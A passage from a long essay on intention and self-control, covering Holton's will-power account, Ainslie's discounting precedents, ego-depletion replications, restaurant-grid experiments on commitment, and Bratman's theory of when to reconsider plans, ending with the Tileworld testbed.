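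These results show that attention matters, but not that the children changed their minds about which reward was better. Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller tested this more directly in 1983, in three studies with 158 third-graders. After waiting ten minutes with the better reward in front of them, children valued it less, but only if they had originally valued the two rewards almost equally. Children also gave up soonest in the conditions where the better reward had lost most of its appeal.

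Holton's explanation is that people who foresee that they are about to give in dislike the thought of acting against their own judgement, so they change the judgement to remove the discomfort. In a review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ferrero (2012) points out that Karniol and Miller's results support only the shift in judgement, not this explanation. The tempting thing may instead fill a person's attention until its merits look larger. Holton also does not explain why people relieve the discomfort by changing their judgement rather than their expectation that they will give in.

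Some children may also have had good reason to stop waiting. In a later experiment, an adult promised 28 children better art materials but brought them to only some of the children. In the marshmallow test that followed, the children who had received the materials waited about twelve minutes on average, and the others waited about three. A child who eats the marshmallow after learning that adults break their promises isn't showing weakness of will.

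Judgement shifts create a problem even if they occur in only some cases. If Nora has already come to agree with her friends, her judgement can't be what gets her to the airport.

### Three models of resistance

Holton compares three accounts of how people keep resolutions. On the first, which he calls Humean, people have only beliefs and desires and act on whichever desire is strongest. The second adds intentions as a separate state, as Bratman does, but the stronger state still determines what the person does. Nora keeps her resolution to leave if it is stronger than her desire to stay, and otherwise she stays. The third account, which Holton defends, adds a separate capacity of will-power. Two people with equally strong resolutions and temptations may then act differently because one is better at keeping her resolutions.

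The first account has trouble with a smoker who wants to quit soon and also wants each cigarette as it comes. She can always smoke this one and quit after it, so if she acts on her strongest desire, she never quits, even if she wants to quit more than she wants any single cigarette.

A defender of the Humean account can add a further desire. If the smoker sets a date to quit and badly wants to be someone who keeps her resolutions, she can't satisfy that desire and also smoke on the day. Holton replies that the desire would have to be so strong that it would amount to a fetish. The other option is to add beliefs, an approach the psychiatrist George Ainslie has developed in the most detail.

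### Treating one choice as a precedent

Ainslie starts from the hyperbolic formula for discounting, V = A/(1 + kD). Suppose that every Friday a woman can have either 50 units at once or 100 units three days later, and that k is 0.5 per day. This Friday the smaller reward is worth 50 to her and the larger one 100/2.5, or 40, so she takes the smaller. But suppose she adds up the rewards from this Friday and the next three:

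| Choice | 50 units at once | 100 units three days later | Running lead of the larger rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| This Friday | 50.0 | 40.0 | −10.0 |
| In one week | 11.1 | 16.7 | −4.4 |
| In two weeks | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.2 |
| In three weeks | 4.3 | 7.7 | +3.2 |
| Total | 71.7 | 74.9 | |

The larger rewards are worth more as a series, even though the first of the smaller ones is available immediately. This is because a person prefers the smaller reward only when it is very close, and all but one of the Fridays are still some way off.

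Adding up the rewards in a series doesn't change the preference of someone who discounts exponentially. For her, the ratio between the values of the two rewards is the same at any distance, so the totals have the same ratio. If she prefers the smaller reward in a single choice, she also prefers it for the whole series.

But the woman would do better still to take the 50 units today and wait on every later Friday, which is worth 84.9 to her. The worst outcome is to wait today and give in on the other three Fridays, which is worth 61.7. So she gains 10 by giving in today, whatever she does later. But if she reasons like this every week, she ends up with 71.7 when she could have had 74.9.

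Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, describes the problem of self-control as a prisoner's dilemma between one person's successive selves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone refuses than if everyone cooperates. Pollution often has this structure, since each polluter saves money by polluting but everyone has to breathe the polluted air.

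Ainslie's solution is that people treat the present choice as a test case. If the woman thinks that whatever she does today she will probably go on doing, then by giving in she loses both this week's larger reward and her grounds for expecting the later ones. The expected rewards of the whole series now count against the 50 units in front of her, so she can resist without a special faculty. People make such rules for themselves about food, drink and money, and they argue with themselves about exceptions. A smoker may allow herself a cigarette on her birthday, because birthdays are rare and easy to tell from other days, but an exception for stressful days would soon apply so often that the rule no longer restrained her.

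Precedents can also do harm. In one of Ainslie's examples, a student means to speak up in class but loses her nerve. If she takes this as evidence of how she will behave in future, she may conclude that she can't talk in class and may stop trying, to avoid risking her courage in other situations.

Bratman objects to talk of bargains between selves. Gold also drops the bargain but keeps the several selves. She suggests that the woman can ask what she should do as a person who lasts through all the Fridays, instead of what she should do now. The woman then does her part in the best combination of choices, as a member of a team would. This does not explain why she would ask that question when the 50 units are in front of her.

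### The beliefs a precedent needs

Holton argues that for Ainslie's method to work, the smoker would have to believe two things. The first, which he calls Effective, is that if she resists this cigarette, she will give up for good. The second, Necessary, is that if she doesn't resist it, she won't give up. She needs the first belief to have any reason to think that resisting achieves something, and the second because otherwise she could smoke this one and still expect to stop.

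He doubts that a reasonable person would believe either. Refusing the first cigarette is fairly easy and continuing to refuse for weeks is hard, so one refusal is poor evidence of success. Many people give up smoking only after several attempts, so one failure doesn't show that all later attempts will fail.

These are good objections to the beliefs as Holton states them, but Ainslie's account needs only weaker ones. In the example of the four Fridays, waiting on the last three is worth 34.9 to the woman now and giving in on them is worth 21.7, a difference of 13.2. She gives up 10 by waiting today, so waiting is worthwhile if it raises her chance of waiting on the later Fridays by about 76 percentage points. If she considers ten Fridays, the difference grows to 24.9 and about 40 points are enough. She can admit that one lapse might not ruin everything, as long as she thinks it would make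 further lapses a good deal more likely.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello reported in 2001 that undergraduates more often preferred larger, later rewards when they chose for a whole series at once than when they made one choice at a time. But such effects have not been dramatic in experiments with short series and fairly small rewards. Other psychologists found that people who knew they would face similar choices later were *more* likely to take the tempting option now, apparently because they expected to behave better next time and so felt less guilty.

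The two findings are consistent if the effect depends on whether a person's present choice commits her to later ones. The undergraduates who chose for a whole series couldn't indulge today and leave restraint for later, but people who only know that more choices are coming can, which is the 84.9 plan. So the experiments support Ainslie's arithmetic better than they support his claim that people ordinarily treat their choices as precedents. Relapse gives that claim some support, because people who have been resisting drink or cigarettes often abruptly lose confidence after a lapse in their ability to resist the next time, as they would if the lapse had destroyed something they were relying on.

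Holton's main objection is that if Ainslie were right, keeping a resolution would just be a matter of one desire beating another, yet it feels like a struggle. People who hold back an emotion or an impulse also show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure. Ainslie answers that people fight temptation in two ways. They can suppress the thought of it, which takes effort, or they can treat the choice as a precedent, which need not take effort. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction but argue that the second way, resolve, takes effort too. They think the apparently effortless cases are habits that earlier efforts have established.

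### Will-power and refusing to reconsider

According to Holton, the effort of will-power lies in refusing to reconsider a resolution. When a person reconsiders a resolution, she suspends it, even if she goes on to confirm it. This is dangerous when she is tempted, because the temptation has already begun to corrupt the judgement she uses to weigh her reasons.

She can't just put the resolution out of her mind either. Someone who lights cigarettes without thinking has to watch her hands, and so has to think about cigarettes. Holton recommends rehearsal, his term for reminding oneself of the resolution, and perhaps of the reasons for it, without reopening the question. Some of Mischel's children did this when they murmured that they were waiting for the two cookies.

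You can decide not to reopen a resolution, because reopening it takes several steps and you can decline to take them. Holton concedes that if someone tells you not to think of the number two, you will think of it. But if they tell you not to work out a long multiplication, you can easily comply, because that also takes several steps. The thought of staying with her friends will come to Nora on Sunday whatever she does, but she needn't go on to work out how much Monday is worth.

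This advice also avoids the bootstrapping problem. On Holton's account, resolving to fly gives Nora a reason not to reopen the question in response to the desires she expected, rather than a reason to fly. Only unusual circumstances defeat that reason. Once she reopens the question, her resolution is one consideration among others. Whether she can still rationally keep to it is a separate problem.

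### What happened to ego depletion

None of this shows that will-power is a separate capacity. For that, Holton relied largely on experiments on ego depletion, the supposed tendency of self-control to weaken with use. In the best-known experiment, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998, hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh baking. Some of the 67 students had to eat radishes and leave the chocolates alone, and then all of them tried to solve unsolvable puzzles. The radish eaters gave up after about eight minutes and the chocolate eaters after about nineteen. In another experiment, people who had suppressed their feelings during a film let go of a handgrip sooner. Holton argued that it would be odd for one resolution to weaken an unrelated one, and that it is simpler to suppose both draw on a single capacity, which the first task has tired.

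Later and much larger studies have not confirmed this. In 2016 Martin Hagger led a replication in which 23 laboratories gave the same pair of computer tasks to 2,141 people. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another replication, led by Kathleen Vohs and published in 2021, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06. Some psychologists still dispute whether these tasks were demanding enough to tire anyone. But if will-power were a muscle that a few minutes' work could noticeably exhaust, studies this large should have detected the effect.

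Other results count against the muscle model of will-power even where a depletion effect appears. People who only expect a demanding task hold back in the same way as people who have just finished one, and expecting a task can't have used up any will-power. Dewitte, Bruyneel and Geyskens (2009) found that exercising self-control in one choice makes a second choice easier when the two involve similar conflicts.

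Holton wrote that the findings were too recent to be secure, but he has other evidence. Reformed drinkers relapse more often when they are depressed, anxious or tired, and these states seem to weaken all of a person's resolutions together. Bad moods make dieters eat more but tend to make other people eat less, so the mood doesn't seem simply to make food more attractive. But Ainslie could explain this too. Someone who is depressed expects to fail later, so she has little to lose by giving in today.

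Without depletion, the case for a separate faculty is weak. Ginet, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, another review of Holton's book, had already found it unclear what the claim meant and what could show it to be true. A more modest claim is still defensible, that refusing to reconsider is a skill people have in different degrees. Someone can badly want to keep a resolution and lack the skill to do it, just as someone can badly want to play the violin and lack the skill. Even this modest claim distinguishes Holton's account from the two on which only the strength of desires and intentions matters.

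### Can temptation spread to the resolution itself?

In his book, Holton describes a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and the other not to let the first be deflected. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that the second intention is no safer from deflection than the first.

Her argument uses the principle that if something seems to give you a reason to pursue an end, and only one rational way of achieving it is open to you, you will seem to have an equally strong reason to take that way. Consider a woman who has resolved not to eat doughnuts and finds a box of them at work:

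1. The temptation makes it seem to her that she has a reason to eat one.
2. She can rationally break her resolution only on purpose, so she seems to have a reason to intend to eat one.
3. She can't rationally intend both to eat one and not to, so she seems to have a reason to give up her intention not to.
4. She can't rationally give that up without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider.
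5. She also intends not to reconsider, and it would be irrational to act against that intention while she still has it. So she seems to have a reason to give it up as well.
6. She can't rationally give it up without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to do that too.

The doughnut therefore tempts her to abandon the second intention as strongly as the first. Holton himself needs something like the first four steps to explain why temptation threatens ordinary intentions, and the last two use the same reasoning. A third intention to protect the second would fail in the same way. Will-power doesn't obviously help either, since we have no reason to expect her to have more of it for the second intention than for the first.

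Liberman claims only that the second intention adds no reliable protection unless something supports it that doesn't equally support the first, not that people always give in. Holton's theory seems to supply such support. The woman knows that she judges badly when there are doughnuts in front of her. This is a reason not to deliberate there, but it has no bearing on whether doughnuts are good for her. It would support her second intention whatever the first was about. She can still give in to temptation if she comes to believe that today is different and that she is thinking quite clearly. But that takes a further change of mind, and she may leave the room before it happens.

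Liberman proposes that a resolution is an intention together with a *desire* not to reconsider it. People rationally act against some of their desires every day, so the woman need not give up the desire before reconsidering, and the fifth step fails. The desire can survive and continue to discourage her from reconsidering. Liberman adds that she has a reason for this desire unrelated to sugar, because she cares about carrying out her plans.

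Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, applies the same objection to this proposal. If a tempting desire can overpower her desire to avoid doughnuts, it is unclear why it wouldn't also overpower her desire to be someone who carries out her plans. Carrying out one's plans also doesn't require keeping every resolution, since a runner who never departs from her training schedule is likely to injure herself. Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that doesn't feel it. That may be the best answer in the long run, but it doesn't help someone who is already tempted.

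### Resolutions as promises to oneself

Holton and Liberman both look for something that keeps the question of whether to stick to a resolution closed. Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, asks why giving in would be a mistake even if the question has been reopened. She starts from Sartre's story of a gambler who resolves to quit because he fears ruin and disappointing his family. The next day, at the gambling table, he finds that his resolve is only a memory. He sincerely changes his mind and plays. One evening needn't ruin him, so the general benefits of keeping resolutions don't explain what he does wrong *that* evening.

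Sun answers that by resolving to quit he gave himself a new reason not to play, much as he would have by promising someone else. If a friend promises to meet Nora's plane, Nora can rely on that and plan her evening. She can likewise rely on her own resolution to watch one episode of a series and then write, which is what makes watching any television sensible. T. M. Scanlon bases the duty to keep promises on the expectations they create, and David Owens bases it on our interest in having authority over what others do. Sun argues that on either theory resolutions should bind too.

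This seems to invite the bootstrapping objection, but Sun replies that nobody raises it against promises. A promise to meet a flight lapses if the airline cancels the flight, and resolutions lapse in similar ways. Sun accepts that someone who resolves to watch television when she knows she ought to work gains a reason to watch, but a weak one that leaves her with more reason to work. On Sun's view, a resolution gives a strong reason only if it expresses where the person stands, in Bratman's sense.

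Resolutions differ from promises to other people because the person to whom you make a promise can release you from it. If Nora promised her brother that she would be on the plane, only he can release her, but if she promised herself, she can release herself, and on Sunday afternoon she will want to. For this reason some philosophers deny that anyone can make a binding promise to herself.

Sun could say that Nora lacks the authority to release herself from her resolution while she is strongly tempted, just as a man's consent may not count when he is drunk. This is plausible, but it makes the comparison with promises less important. Nora is then bound by her resolution because Thursday's decision, rather than Sunday's change of mind, counts as her own, and she may well disagree about that on Sunday.

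## Is an intention more than a desire and a belief?

Nora's resolution seems to be something she acquired on Thursday and can keep or abandon on Sunday, whether it works through will-power or as a promise to herself. Philosophers who reduce intention to desire and belief deny that she acquired any kind of state beyond those two. On their view, when Nora decided to fly, she came to want the flight more than any other option open to her and to expect that she would take it.

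### What the reduction predicts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Audi proposed a simple version of the view in 1973, holding that to intend an action is to believe that one will do it and to have an appropriate desire that guides one towards it. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, takes Audi's account to imply that someone who forms an intention to mow a lawn comes to want to mow it more than to do anything else.

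Wayne Davis objected that the desire and the belief might be unrelated. Suppose Nora wants above all to be on the plane, but expects to be on it only because her brother has threatened to carry her there. Davis therefore required that she believe she will fly *because* she wants to. But then her belief only reflects what her desire is already leading her to do, and plays no part in getting her to the airport.

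Both versions explain Nora's conduct by her desire, so testing the reduction means testing what desires can explain. Let V(fly) and V(stay) be how strongly she wants each option at a given moment. If an intention is just the strongest desire plus an expectation, she will switch as soon as V(stay) is greater than V(fly), by however little. If Bratman is right, she will normally switch only when V(stay) is greater than V(fly) + m, where the margin m exists because she has decided to fly. The two views also differ about ties. If two flights suit her equally well and she has picked one, on Bratman's view she will keep to it, but her desires alone would give her no reason to favour it.

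Testing these predictions requires a measure of V that does not depend on what Nora does. If her strongest desire is by definition the one she acts on, nothing she does could count against the reduction. Experimenters therefore assume that how much people want an option depends on its reward and how hard it is to reach. A reductionist may reject that assumption. Sinhababu, a reductionist, accepts that a desire-belief account has to explain the facts Bratman points to, including the resistance of intentions to reconsideration.

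### Two equally good restaurants

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the predictions with a computer game. Players used the arrow keys to move a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally distant restaurants. The experimenters asked them to use as few steps as possible, offered a bonus for doing so, and never mentioned intentions. They also warned players that each step had a 10 per cent chance of a random drift pushing the figure into a neighbouring square.

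In the first nine rounds the drifts were random. In the tenth, once the player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the figure one square the opposite way. This left the chosen restaurant two steps farther away than the other. Of 50 students, 35 still went to the chosen restaurant, and none of them had noticed anything unusual about the last drift.

For comparison, the experimenters ran a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that picks each step by the total future reward it expects. The model makes some random errors, but it keeps no record of where it was heading. In 50 simulated runs, it never went to the original restaurant.

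The random drifts sometimes left the two restaurants equally far away. Players then carried on to the original one in 30 of 41 cases, and the model did so in 26 of 52. A slight preference would break a tie, so these cases show only that players had some preference for the restaurant they had chosen. In the tenth round, that preference had to be worth more than two steps.

### Giving up an option that costs nothing to keep

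In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues placed barriers on the grid so that the player came to a crossroads. One path led to only one restaurant, while the other was just as short but kept both within reach. Under the model, the two paths were equally good. Among 20 students, about 86 per cent took the path to a single restaurant when they reached the crossroads after four steps, and about 80 per cent did so after six. They showed no clear preference when they reached it at the start or after one step.

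An online replication with 61 people partly confirmed this. When the crossroads came after four steps, people chose the path that led to only one restaurant 64 per cent of the time. Unexpectedly, when it came right at the start, they chose that path only 34 per cent of the time, so people who had not had time to decide preferred to keep both restaurants within reach. Neither preference appeared on maps with the same barriers but with the restaurants moved so that either path kept both within reach.

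Cheng and colleagues compare the players to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. A player who has settled on one restaurant can reach it just as quickly by the path that leaves other options open, so the experiment counts against the model that maximises reward. The planning theory did not predict the result either, since Bratman did not think that people ordinarily carry out their intentions by making the alternatives unavailable.

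A third experiment tested whether people commit to their next goal before they finish the current one. Twenty students played a game with two targets on the screen, and each time they reached one, a new one appeared. Players who had planned ahead would already have settled on the old target, the one that remained. When the old and new targets were equally distant, the students chose the old one more often than chance and set off towards it about 50 milliseconds sooner. When one target was five steps farther away than the other, they went to the farther one in 17 per cent of rounds if it was old and in 4 per cent if it was new.

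The fitted curve gives an estimate of m in this game. The old target's advantage was 0.47 on the model's scale, and each step of distance counted for 0.56, so being old made up for about 0.84 of a step. That is much less than the two steps most players gave up in the first game. The difference makes sense if people hold more firmly to a goal they are already pursuing than to one that is next. But the old target had also been on the screen longer, and players may have had more time to work out how to get there.

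### The effect of company

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the first game with 50 new players, each alone in a room. This time 56 per cent went on to the original restaurant after the final drift. In another group, where someone sat diagonally behind the player and read a book, 86 per cent did. The figure was 88 per cent for people who thought they were playing alongside another person but were watching software, and 92 per cent for people who really were playing alongside someone. All three of these groups took more unnecessary steps in the last round than the people who played alone.

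The reader's effect is hard to explain as a matter of saving effort, because she changed neither the distances nor the work of planning a route. A reductionist can explain it by another desire. People may want to look like they finish what they start, and want this more when they have company. This doesn't explain why more than half persisted when alone, unless people also care how they look to themselves. Cheng and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2023, that people have an imagined observer in mind even when they act alone.

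Research with children gives a different kind of evidence. In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues tested 50 children aged five and six. The six-year-olds stuck to a future goal after a better opportunity appeared, but the five-year-olds did not, and children with better control of their attention persisted more. Five-year-olds already have plenty of desires and beliefs, so the older children probably hadn't just gained more of these. But they may only have become better at ignoring distractions in general. In a simpler task by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, children as young as four kept to a goal they had chosen, such as helping a hungry kitten, even after it became harder than the alternative.

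### Progress, attention and brain damage

Players in these games had little to lose by switching, but in ordinary life people who abandon a goal often lose the work they have put into it. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, built this loss into a fishing game. (The first author is the psychologist Eleanor Holton, not the philosopher Richard Holton.) On each turn, players chose between different amounts of octopus, crab and fish. They earned money only when a net was full, and a net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched lost what was in it.

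The researchers compared 30 players with a model that simulated many possible future offers and chose whichever kind would probably fill a net soonest. In this model, the contents of the net already count in favor of continuing. The players were still less willing to switch than the model predicted, and they became more reluctant as the net filled.

They also paid less attention to the alternatives. As a net filled, good offers of other seafood lost their influence on players faster than bad offers of the kind they were collecting did. In a separate memory task, pictures of the three kinds flashed on the screen, and players best remembered the location of the kind they were collecting, though this had no effect on their offers. The players who showed this memory advantage most strongly also tended to persist most. This looks like a cruder version of the filter in Bratman's theory. A traveller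 who has arranged to see a friend rules out the afternoon limousine because the two conflict, but these players seem just to have noticed the alternatives less.

In brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low down at the front of the brain, tracked a player's progress even between choices, and did so more strongly in people who persisted more. The researchers then gave the game to 23 patients with damage in various brain areas. Only damage to this region was associated with less persistence. The five patients with this damage filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people of the same age, and their choices were no more random. They had apparently lost some of the usual excess persistence but could still judge when to switch.

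Five patients are too few to show how large the effect is. It is also unclear what they had lost. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a 2026 review, links parts of the same region to comparing the values of options. This allows a reductive reading, on which a half-full net was simply worth less to these patients than to other people.

### Progress as a source of value

Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) developed a reductive explanation of this kind in *Building momentum*. In their game, players collected tokens of cats, hats and cars, and scored whenever they had seven of one sort. They could switch to another sort at any time without losing any tokens. Every 30 rounds, a different token became the easiest to get.

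Suppose a player has five cats and one hat, and needs seven of either to complete a set. Each turn now yields a cat with a 20 per cent chance or a hat with an 80 per cent chance. On average, she would need 2/0.2 = 10 turns to get the two missing cats and 6/0.8 = 7.5 turns to get the six missing hats, so she should collect hats. But people favoured the set nearest completion too much, and they completed fewer sets than a model that looked ahead. Telling them the probabilities, but not which token was the common one, reduced this bias without removing it.

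Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that people value a goal by its "momentum", the progress already made multiplied by the current rate of progress. For the cats this is 5/7 × 0.2, or about 0.14, and for the hats it is 1/7 × 0.8, or about 0.11. The player stays with the cats because she values them more. This explanation involves no separate commitment. The full version of the model, in which players learn the rates as they go, fitted their choices better than the alternatives.

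### Which explanations survive

Momentum could also explain why people in the fishing game persisted more as their nets filled, but it doesn't explain the first restaurant game. Until a player showed which restaurant she was heading for, every useful step had brought her equally close to both, and the drift cancelled the first step that favoured one of them. So she had made no more progress towards her restaurant than towards the other, and had no larger sunk cost in it.

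The effort of switching doesn't explain what people did in the token game either, because those who had left the fuller set tended to go back to it, which meant switching again. In the restaurant game, changing course meant only pressing a different key, though redirecting oneself may take some mental effort.

Habit is harder to rule out. The restaurants were in new places each round, so nobody had a habit of going to a particular one. But in the first nine rounds, the original restaurant was usually still the nearer one after a drift, and players reached it 96 per cent of the time. Some players may have learned to correct for a drift without looking at the map again. The experimenters could test this by putting the deliberate drift in the first round, or by making a change of course the right response in half of the practice rounds.

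The rival explanation that Cheng and colleagues take most seriously is that following an earlier plan saves computation, because the player does not have to work out a new route. They reply that an open grid takes little working out, and that comparing the two paths at a crossroads takes effort too. But the saved-computation explanation isn't really a rival to Bratman's, since he thinks people have intentions partly because deliberation takes effort. To save effort in this way, a player has to store the result of her earlier choice and act on it without checking whether it is still best. A reductionist can say that she has stored a belief that her restaurant is the nearer one. If so, she should change course as soon as the screen shows her the two distances.

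A more decisive experiment would copy the comparison between Nora and the woman who was given the same ticket but never decided to fly. One group would choose between two equal restaurants. A second group would start towards a restaurant the program had picked, expecting to end up there. Everyone would then take over the controls at the same point, with both routes and distances on the screen, and the other restaurant would become slightly closer. The experimenters would also ask how much each person would pay to have the figure taken to the original restaurant automatically. If the two groups switched equally often, deciding would have added nothing. If those who had chosen stuck with their restaurant more often, but didn't value arriving there more than the others did, a stronger desire for the outcome could not explain the difference.

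A reductionist could still say that choosing gives people a new desire to carry out what they have chosen. That desire would begin with the decision, resist reconsideration and disappear when the person dropped the plan. It would also have to differ from ordinary desires because wanting to eat at two restaurants when there is time for only one is not irrational, but something seems wrong with having decided on both.

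## When should a plan be reopened?

Most players in the restaurant game carried on to a restaurant that had become two steps farther away than the other. They would have done better then to look at the screen again. But a person who reconsidered her plans whenever anything changed would lose most of the benefits of planning. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman tries to say when new information should lead someone to reconsider. He assumes that she still wants the same things for their own sake and that only her beliefs about her circumstances have changed.

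### Three kinds of news

Suppose that on the Saturday of her weekend away, Nora has decided, like the person in Bratman's example, to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If she hears that a burst pipe has closed the theatre, she can't rationally go on intending to see the play, so she has to reconsider. She has no need to reconsider if she hears that her favourite actor is in the play or that the pianist is ill, because that news only strengthens her decision.

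Other news falls between these. Nora may find at the box office that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she has enough money with her. She may learn that the concert is cheaper than she thought, or pass a poster for a string quartet she hadn't known about. In each case she can still go to the play, but her reasons for preferring it are now weaker. Bratman calls such news a prima facie trigger of reconsideration, meaning that it counts in favour of reconsidering but may not be enough to justify it.

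### What reconsidering costs

Reconsidering a plan takes time, and it takes longer once other plans depend on it. Nora has arranged to meet Anna in the foyer and has booked a table next door for afterwards. To consider the concert seriously, she has to work out whether Anna would come, whether the restaurant would change the booking and how to get across town.

Suppose all this is as bad for her as losing $8. At the price she expected, the play would be worth $60 to her after she paid for the ticket, and the concert would be worth $50. The table shows what happens if the ticket costs more than she expected.

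| Extra cost of the ticket | Play now worth | Concert worth | Gain from switching | Gain minus cost of reconsidering | Type of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $55 | $50 | none | −$8 | She wouldn't change her plan |
| $15 | $45 | $50 | $5 | −$3 | She would change it, but it isn't worth reconsidering |
| $30 | $30 | $50 | $20 | +$12 | She would change it, and it is worth reconsidering |

If the ticket costs an extra $15, Nora would switch to the concert on reconsidering, but she does better not to reconsider. A woman in the same situation who had made no plan would have to think about the evening anyway, and might reasonably choose the concert. So Nora's decision affects what it is reasonable for her to do, although it adds nothing to the merits of the play. Someone who holds that only present attitudes matter can accept this much, because the effort of rethinking is a fact about Nora's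 present situation.

### Leaving it to habit

Nora can't consult such a table at the box office. To find out which row she is in, she would have to compare the two evenings, which is the work she is trying to avoid. She could deliberate about whether to deliberate, but that takes effort too, and Bratman thinks that anyone who did it regularly would get hopelessly tangled up. People mostly rely on rough policies and on what happens to catch their attention or strike them as a problem. He groups these as habits of reconsideration.

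A habit can be worth having even if it sometimes leads to mistakes. Suppose Nora meets twenty triggers in a year. In twelve of them she wouldn't change her plan, in five she would gain $5 by changing it, and in three she would gain $20. If she reconsiders every time, at $8 each, she gains $85 and spends $160, so she is $75 worse off than if she never reconsiders. If she reconsiders only when a price shocks her, she does so three times. Twice she gains $20, and once she finds that the alternative has gone up as well. She gains $40 and spends $24, which leaves her $16 ahead. A perfect habit would have left her $36 ahead, but she missed one $20 gain, on an evening when she would have loved the quartet and its price wasn't unusual.

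According to Bratman, Nora was still reasonable to go to the play that evening because she was following a good enough habit. The same two-level reasoning applied earlier to Timna's habit of continuing to study. Since Anna relies on Nora to turn up, the best habit may be firmer than it would be if its only benefit were to spare Nora some thought.

### Smart's objection and the obvious case

This reasoning is open to the charge of rule-worship that Smart (1956) brought against rule-utilitarianism in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*. The charge applies to Nora if the ticket costs an extra $30 and she can see at a glance that the play is no longer worth it. She is what Bratman calls a reflective agent, because she wants to justify both her habits and what she does tonight, and the usual benefits of her habit don't justify going in tonight.

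Bratman considers replying that any good habit would include an escape clause telling an agent to reconsider when the benefit is obvious. He thinks this is normally right but not guaranteed. If we judge habits by their results, we have to allow that one without an escape clause might sometimes do better. The toxin puzzle might be such a case, since a person there gains by intending something she will later have no reason to do.

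So he restricts the two-level theory instead. He treats obvious cases the same way as the closure of the theatre, which obliges Nora to reconsider. It needn't be obvious what she should do instead of seeing the play.

The restriction makes sense as far as saving effort is concerned. Nora's habit is useful because it spares her a comparison, but when the result is obvious, the comparison takes little effort anyway. However, the restriction also gives up any benefit that depends on sticking to a plan even when one can see that dropping it would be better, and Edward McClennen thinks such benefits are a reason to reject the restriction.

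Bratman makes an exception for people who have a special reason to distrust their own judgement. This applies to Nora on Sunday, when she is with her friends and it may seem obvious that one more evening is worth missing the plane. She has a reason to distrust that thought, because she foresaw on Thursday that she would have it. If the temptation had surprised her, the exception might not have helped, because a judgement distorted by temptation can feel as clear as a sound one.

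### Six views of stability

Bratman compares his theory with five others. In all six, intentions exist in addition to ordinary desires and beliefs, but the theories differ on why intentions should resist reconsideration.

| View | Why an intention should be stable |
|---|---|
| Interim report, which Davidson's remarks suggest | Only because the reasons for the action still hold |
| Interim report plus costs | Also because reconsidering has costs of its own |
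| Restricted two-level view based on costs | Because habits that save these costs are reasonable to follow, except when reconsidering is obviously worth it |
| Restricted two-level view with coordination, which Bratman defends | The same, but good habits also help people coordinate |
| Unrestricted two-level view, which he attributes to McClennen | The same, but without the exception for obvious cases |
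| Intrinsic stability, perhaps held by Michael Robins | Because of something in the nature of intentions |

Most of these views differ on what Nora should do. If the ticket costs an extra $15, the interim-report view gives her no reason to stick with the play, but the trouble of reconsidering does. If it costs an extra $30 and she doesn't notice that this makes the concert better, a view that considers only the trouble of reconsidering implies that she should have thought again, and only an appeal to habit can excuse her. If she does notice, both restricted views imply that she should reconsider, while the unrestricted view may imply that she should go in to the play. Bratman suspects that intrinsic stability leads to bootstrapping, because it would give a foolish decision authority just for being a decision.

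A reply in the same journal, *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), explains stability as a by-product of scheduling. Any system whose reasoning takes time has to schedule its mental tasks, and while it is busy with one it isn't reconsidering another. On this account, its intentions will persist to some extent whatever habits it has, so stability needs no special habits that reflection can override. The reply also denies that reflection can override every rule of human practical reasoning, and so rejects this ability as a way of distinguishing people from machines.

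Scheduling probably explains much ordinary persistence. Nora doesn't rethink the play while looking for her coat. But a schedule has to give some questions priority over others, and it can do this well or badly. If a shocking price makes her reconsider the play before anything else, that is one of the habits Bratman is talking about. And if she has an idle hour before the curtain goes up, she has time to rethink the evening, but Anna is still relying on her.

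Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, similarly distinguishes inertia from reasonable stability. An intention has inertia if it tends to last until the time for action. It is reasonably stable if the person is also ready to reconsider it when she should. Makowski thinks Bratman's later account still leans towards inertia. Besides the drawbacks of reconsidering and our habits, the account relies on a snowball effect, in which acting on a plan makes it more sensible to continue. Once Nora has reached the theatre, for instance, she would have to cross town to get to the concert hall.

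Makowski proposes that plans should also have plasticity, meaning enough flexibility to suit the planner's surroundings. He has in mind unstable surroundings, where people often abandon intentions without reconsidering them. This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't specify how flexible plans should be. In the 1990s, computer scientists began to measure how the right amount of flexibility changes with the surroundings.

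### Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described a testbed for studying this question in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A simulated robot moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles, and earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and vanish while it works. The robot follows a design by Bratman and colleagues, in which the current plan filters out options that conflict with it unless something about an option overrides the filter.

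Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the original override compared only points. The robot considered a new hole if it was worth more than the current one by a margin the experimenter chose. It could then deliberate in a more demanding way. For example, it could divide a hole's points by the sum of the robot's distance from the hole and twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed.

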